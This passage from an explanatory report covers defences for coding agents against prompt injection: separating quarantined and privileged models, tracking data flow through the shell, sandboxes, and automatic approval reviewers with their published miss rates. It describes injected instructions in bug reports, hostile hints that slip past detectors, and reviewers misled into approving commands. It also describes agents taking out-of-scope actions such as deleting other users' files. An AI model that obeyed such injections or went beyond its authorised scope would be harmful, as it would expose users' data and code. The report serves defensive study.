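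A CaMeL program could avoid the problem by asking the quarantined model for a complete patch, applying it, running the tests and pushing the result. The order of the steps would be safe, but the model exposed to the stranger's text would be writing the shop's login code. The interpreter would tag the patch as untrusted, and a strict rule would block every push until the developer reviewed it.

### Letting a little information through

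Two designs loosen the separation for this kind of task. Both research teams tested them with GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues from Python projects, after injecting instructions into the issues.

Jacob and colleagues let only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from fixed lists pass from the quarantined side. Their bug-fixing agent works as follows:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the project. It fills in a form with the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and a list of suspicious code regions, each with a file number, a role and line numbers.
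2. A planning agent receives the form but not the report. It examines a clean copy of the project and writes three possible plans.
3. A judge that can see the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. A privileged agent makes the fix on a clean copy, using the form and the chosen plan.

For the login bug, the form could contain "improper parsing" and a reference to lines 40 to 52 of `src/login.py`. It has no field for the words "plus sign", so the privileged agent must work out from the code which addresses fail.

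Twin Agent, by Hu and colleagues, instead allows short free-text hints. An Explore Agent reads the report and follows the progress of a Safe Agent, which runs the commands. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, such as "Login rejects plus signs; check the pattern in src/login.py". A detector blocks suspicious hints. The design assumes that an attack on a recent model needs more text than a hint can hold.

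| Study | What the acting agent receives from the report | Bugs fixed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | The full text | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Jacob and colleagues | Numbers and fixed choices | 45.0% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | The full text | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0%, or 4.7% when the attack targeted this design |

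The studies used different agents and different sets of issues (180 and 232), so the rows can be compared only within each study. Complete separation is useless for this task because the acting agent never learns what to fix. The form recovers much of the lost ability, and the hints recover all of it.

Allowing hints removes the guarantee, however. Hu and colleagues optimised short hostile hints and planted instructions in the reports for the Explore Agent to copy them. In a single-step test, it did so every time. Over full tasks, hostile hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11. When they reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded, so the defence's failures seem to be random. Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

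Jacob and colleagues' form can still carry false information, even though it can't contain an instruction. A hostile bug report could direct the privileged agent to harmless code, wasting its time, or to a security check, which the agent might then weaken. They exclude such deception from their guarantee. They also needed considerable testing to find a form that worked for bug reports, and other tasks would need their own forms.

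Both studies treat the bug report as the only hostile input. In Twin Agent, the Safe Agent reads the output of its commands directly, although that output can also contain injected text. A team would have to pass command output through the form or the hints as well, and agents read far more command output than bug reports.

### Tracking data through the shell

A team can also let one agent read everything and restrict its actions according to what it has read. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) does this for shell commands. It runs a command in a sandbox and records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts, instead of trying to predict the command's effects.

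Each source has a label that says whether its content is trusted and who may read it. Flowsh calculates a command's label from everything that may have influenced it:

*L*(command) = *L*(conversation) ⊔ *L*(inserted values) ⊔ *L*(files opened) ⊔ *L*(servers contacted)

The ⊔ operator combines labels by keeping the stricter restrictions, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a result that draws on both.

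Flowsh keeps a command's file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the label permits. It checks network requests before they leave, because it can't undo them. Labels stay with the files, so a later session that opens a file inherits its restrictions.

Under a policy like Kim and colleagues' example, an agent that has read the stranger's report can still edit the shop's code but needs approval to change a Git hook. Once it has also read private code, it also needs approval to contact any server that lacks permission to read that code.

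Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. With an approver who accepted every harmless request, agents completed 67.8 percent of runs, compared with 77.5 percent in a sandbox that allowed everything. With no approver, the figures were 61.8 and 77.9 percent. Of the 86 failed runs with an approver, 21 needed a background process such as a server, which Flowsh stops when a command ends. Each shell call took 0.4 to 1 second instead of less than 0.1, and whole tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer.

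Terminal-Bench is an easy case for Flowsh because the test set-up labels the task files and package registries as trusted. A separate set of office and research tasks is closer to the case of the stranger's bug report. Without an approver, agents completed all 24 runs in which the data was either all trusted or all public, but only 6 of the 27 runs that mixed untrusted and private data. With an approver, they completed 21 of those 27. An agent that reads a public bug report while working on a private code base also mixes untrusted and private data, so it would often get stuck if left unattended.

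The attack tests also used the office and research tasks. Kim and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the hostile text. None of the 40 attacks succeeded without an approver.

### Separate processes for separate models

Willison's quarantined model has no tools, so it needs no sandbox of its own. Jacob and colleagues give their quarantined agent a shell because it has to explore the project. A hostile report could therefore make the agent do damage directly, however carefully the form filters its answer. They ran their agents in containers.

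Wang and Zheng's Sandlock offers a lighter way to keep the two sides apart on Linux. It lets a developer build a pipeline of stages, each with its own rights to files and the network, and pipes carry each stage's output to the next. In their example, one stage reads a private file and another converts the text to capitals. An attacker who took over the second stage could use the text it received but couldn't open the private folder.

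For the bug report, the reading stage could have only a read-only copy of the code and a connection to the model service. The acting stage could write to `src` but have no connection to the issue tracker. If the report led the reading agent to try to delete the project or upload a key, the kernel and Sandlock's supervisor would block the attempt.

Sandlock controls what each stage can do but doesn't check what passes through the pipe. An instruction in a hostile report could still get through, so the developer needs a program between the stages that accepts only valid forms. Wang and Zheng also leave the choice of stages to the developer. If the acting stage needs the network to install a package, the developer has to decide whether to allow that access or add another stage.

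### Guarantees against flexibility

Training can make successful injection attacks rare but can't rule them out, and Willison calls stopping 99 percent of attacks a failing grade in security. A form made of numbers and fixed choices can't carry an instruction, whichever model fills it in, so this protection doesn't depend on how well a new model resists injection.

A coding agent is useful largely because it changes course after each error message, and separating the models restricts its ability to do this. The agent tested by Jacob and colleagues fixed about a third fewer bugs with the form. They expect stronger models to recover some of the loss, but even a stronger model can't use details that the form leaves out.

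The guarantee also covers less in programming than in office work. An attacker gains little from an office assistant that can't send emails outside its plan. A coding agent's plan, however, has to include editing code, and an edit can add a back door without any extra tool call. Keeping untrusted instructions away from the acting agent makes a deliberate back door much less likely, but the agent's edits still need review.

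Losing a third of the fixes is a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that handles public bug reports unattended and can publish code, since a person can take over the bugs it fails to fix. The loss is harder to justify when a developer is watching the agent work on a colleague's report in a sandbox without credentials.

Most teams could start by separating only the steps that the agent can plan in advance. One agent would work in a sandbox, where it could read the report and edit and test code but not push it. An ordinary program that never passes the report to a model would then push the result to a fixed branch, where someone would review it before the shop uses it.

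## Approval prompts, automatic reviewers and the cost to developers

An action needs approval when neither the permission rules nor the sandbox settles whether the agent can take it. While fixing the login test, the agent can edit `src` and run `pytest` freely because the sandbox confines both, and it can't edit `.github` because a rule forbids it. Neither settles whether it can push the branch or download a library from an unlisted site, so someone has to approve or refuse those actions.

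The approval policy sets when the agent must ask for approval. In Codex, `on-request` makes the agent ask when it needs to leave the sandbox, and `untrusted` also makes it ask before running anything except known-safe read commands. `never` turns off the prompts but keeps the sandbox. A granular policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects the rest. A separate setting determines whether the remaining requests go to the developer or to a reviewing model.

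Claude Code offers these choices as permission modes. Manual mode leaves the decision to the developer, and auto mode gives it to a second model. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that this applied on every plan by November 12, although scripted sessions still start in Manual.

### What a person needs to know to judge a command

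A prompt to approve `git push origin fix` shows the developer only those four words. It omits most of what the developer needs to know to answer well: what `git push` does, which changes the branch contains, whether `origin` points to a public repository, and whether the task calls for a push.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives a harder example from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. A person could fully understand the cancel command and still approve cancelling a colleague's job, unless they looked up the owner.

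Anthropic originally relied on approval prompts in Claude Code because developers can usually read shell commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it did not expect office workers to judge a line of shell code that finds and deletes temporary files.

### How attention falls as prompts accumulate

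Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in March. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, puts the rate at 97 percent. These rates don't prove that people stopped reading the prompts, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Users did reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but they may have preferred another approach.

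An experiment in the August article is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a prepared environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

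The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been more careless than a developer on a personal laptop. Selection may also explain part of the decline, since the people who reached 50 prompts could have been the fastest clickers from the start. But even the early rate is far too low for prompts to serve as the main protection.

Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for the shell. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allow every shell command, and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

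OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with approvals and sandboxing off.

New users let the agent run a whole session without individual approvals about 20 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that experienced users do this roughly twice as often but also interrupt the agent more. They watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is a sensible use of attention if they notice problems in time, which gets harder as commands grow longer and several agents run at once.

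### The 84 percent reduction in prompts

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use of Claude Code, largely because sandboxed commands run without a prompt by default.

The 84 percent figure measures only interruptions. Anthropic published no count of damaging actions before and after the change, so the sandbox could be preventing most damage or just allowing it without a prompt. The figure also comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose projects and habits may be unusual.

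The later experiment gives only weak evidence that people read the remaining 16 prompts more carefully, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Whether removing a prompt is safe depends mainly on what the sandbox blocks, and Claude Code's default still leaves the private key readable.

### How Codex's Auto-review works

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that answers approval requests in the developer's place. The sandbox and its limits don't change. Anything that can run inside the sandbox runs without review, and the reviewer receives only requests such as these:

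- a shell command that needs to run with more rights than the sandbox gives it
- a network connection that the sandbox or policy has blocked
- an edit outside the writable folders
- a call to an MCP tool that requires approval
- a visit to a new website in Codex's browser

Permission to control a desktop application still goes to the developer.

The reviewer receives the exact action under review and a shortened transcript containing the developer's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks for missing facts, though it rarely does.

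OpenAI says the reviewer's policy checks for sending out private data, searching for credentials, weakening security in a lasting way, and destructive actions. The outcome then depends on the level of risk.

| Result of the review | What happens to the action |
|---|---|
| Low or medium risk | It can run if the policy allows it |
| High risk | It can run only with enough authorisation from the user, and if no deny rule matches |
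| Critical risk | Codex refuses it |
| The review fails or times out | It does not run |

The third thing that takes a developer's attention is the wording of the original request. An action that the reviewer rates as high risk, such as overwriting a branch's history, may still go ahead if the developer explicitly asked for it.

After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to try to get the same result another way. It can continue in a safer way or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The developer can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the retry goes through the reviewer again, and the policy may still forbid it.

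Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way forward after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone, and answering the prompts at ten seconds each would have taken two hours.

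### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's reviewer checks more actions, because the command sandbox is off by default. Tools that only read or search run without review, and so do file edits inside the project, which version control can usually reverse. Shell commands, web requests, MCP calls and edits outside the project go to a classifier unless a narrow allow rule covers them.

Anthropic applies deny rules and explicit ask rules before the classifier. Auto mode also sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit any code, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the commands most able to cause damage skip the review.

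The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before it answers. In the March tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless calls. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent but also let through more harmful calls.

The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. By default, the classifier trusts only the current repository, so a company must list its other repositories and storage if it wants the agent to use them freely.

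By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a developer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts, or ends the session if it is unattended.

### Published error rates

Both companies tested their reviewers on a mix of real and artificial cases. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. A dash means the test did not measure that kind of error.

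| Reviewer and publication date | Test material | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | – |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | – | 0.9% |
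| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% | – |

The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to everyday work because it comes from actions an agent attempted. It is imprecise because it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent.

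In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change awaiting review) has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

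OpenAI treated staff approvals as the correct answers when it calculated its 0.9 percent figure. People approve things readily, so some of the refusals counted as errors may have been right. OpenAI's injection figure covers three kinds of attack, and the miss rate rises to 9.8 percent when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says most of these extra misses were not serious.

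Even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong blocks than right ones, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose the classifier reviews 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. At Anthropic's March error rates, it would block about 8 of the harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. A mistaken block usually leads to one retry, which is a minor delay compared with the damage from a deleted database.

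Auto mode's 11 percent miss rate on the testers' commands is far lower than the human rate. It caught 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that a classifier is safer than constantly clicking through approval prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic said in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

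Another comparison in Anthropic's August article is weaker. Among real sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But developers chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded without a reviewer, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and shows very little about auto mode's effect. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83 percent of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03 percent in full-access mode, which suggests that Auto-review and the sandbox help. OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test.

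### When the request leaves out the limits

An independent test gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. An answer key for each task listed what the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54 percent of the actions that went outside that list, Codex's approved 93 percent, and Qwen Code's approved 80 percent.

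In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. The agent tried to delete someone else's files, and the reviewer approved the action. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

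| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the first run because the reviewers judged the original requests a second time. These figures can't be used to rank the products, since each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions. They also reflect incomplete requests at least as much as poor judgment by the reviewers. But developers write incomplete requests every day, so the vendors' lower error rates may not hold in practice.

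Using a stronger reviewing model did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more cases with the stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

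Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 reruns with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. A developer in the shop could write "delete only my own merged branches, and leave `main` and the release branches alone". Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so a developer who forgets a limit will benefit less. An attentive developer also has an advantage over a model here, because they may recognise a colleague's branch even if nobody wrote down the rule.

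### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses

An agent and its reviewer are both language models, usually from the same company, and in Yang and colleagues' test of Qwen Code they were the same model. Giving them separate jobs still helps, because training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat the need for approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the action.

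Text that misleads the agent could also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic therefore withholds the agent's own messages and all tool outputs from its classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. This prevents text on a hostile web page from reaching the classifier directly, and prevents the agent's justifications from influencing the classifier's decision. Including the withheld text also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without it, however, the classifier can't check whether a job number came from a real search or the agent invented it.

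Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs, which give it more facts but expose it to injected text. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

Sometimes neither model has the necessary information. Willison describes a malicious package with instructions for the agent to run a helper program before the tests. The helper steals data, but the command looks like ordinary setup. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and a person reading the approval prompt would probably miss it too.

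A reviewer that checks what the user authorised also does little to help when the user has passed on a hostile instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have stopped the attack, because the instruction came from the user.

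Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

### Why developers do without a sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, October 2026) reports a survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2 percent) were running their agent in a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one.

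Most people in the last group had not decided against a sandbox after weighing the effort. Twenty-one said they had never considered one, and 11 knew of no good option. Nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, and 4 had found it too difficult. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

The 33 current and former users reported these difficulties most often:

- setting up tools, logins and settings from scratch (8 people)
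- getting network ports and local connections to work (8)
- sharing files with the host (7)
- installing the sandbox in the first place (5)
- managing several sandboxes (5)

Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties.

Prasakis recruited people through his professional network, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech's online groups, and treats the results as informal. A third of the agent users worked in security, so he expects adoption elsewhere to be lower. But seven people who said they had never used a sandbox also said that the one built into their agent was sufficient, so the survey may have undercounted people who rely on Codex's default sandbox.

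He used the answers to design SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on a Mac. SideKernel automatically shares the current folder with the sandbox, makes the sandbox's network ports available on the host, and keeps Claude Code's login outside the sandbox. He then compared it with four other products in 23 tests, each checking whether a product had a built-in way to do a particular task.

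| Product | File sharing, of 9 | Networking, of 5 | Setup, of 9 | Total, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis wrote the survey, chose the tests and scored his own product, and he acknowledges the risk of bias. He fixed the pass criteria before each round, which reduces that risk, but the total weights every feature equally. Pasting an image into Claude counts as much as allowing network access to selected sites, a feature SideKernel lacks. The tests also check only whether a feature exists, not how easy it is to use or how well the sandbox resists attack. Nobody has yet formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

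### Weighing the costs against less supervision

Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages on Linux, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a change to a system security policy. Watchman, which tracks file changes for test programs such as Jest, doesn't work in the sandbox, so developers have to run Jest without it. Anthropic describes the loss of speed as minimal, so the time developers lose to a command sandbox mostly goes into finding and fixing such problems.

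A virtual machine has other drawbacks. A company's security software can't inspect what happens inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic offers event logs afterwards instead of live monitoring. In the first version, the whole product was unusable if the machine failed during startup, so Anthropic moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside.

Automatic review requires extra model calls, although Anthropic stopped charging for them on several Claude Code plans in August. Anthropic reports that people who adopted auto mode on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25 percent more proposed code changes. However, the most enthusiastic users may have adopted it first, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality.

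Anthropic argues that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight. This is reasonable for whatever stays inside the boundary, but less so for anything allowed to cross it. If the shop's tests can't read the private key or reach the internet, a developer gains almost nothing by approving each run. But in one case reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file made Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own service. The sandbox was working as designed, because its network rules had to allow that service.

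Setting up a sandbox takes work mostly at the start of a project, while approval prompts continue for as long as the agent runs. For most teams, the sandbox is therefore worth setting up, even if the first day is frustrating. When harmless actions keep triggering reviews, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox boundary, for example by adding one writable folder or allowing one exact test command, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

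In the shop, edits and tests could run in the sandbox, and an automatic reviewer could handle occasional requests such as a download from a new site. The developer would approve new packages and anything that touches production, where Anthropic still recommends human review, and would read the finished change before merging it. The developer would then have a few decisions to make each day, with enough context to judge each one.
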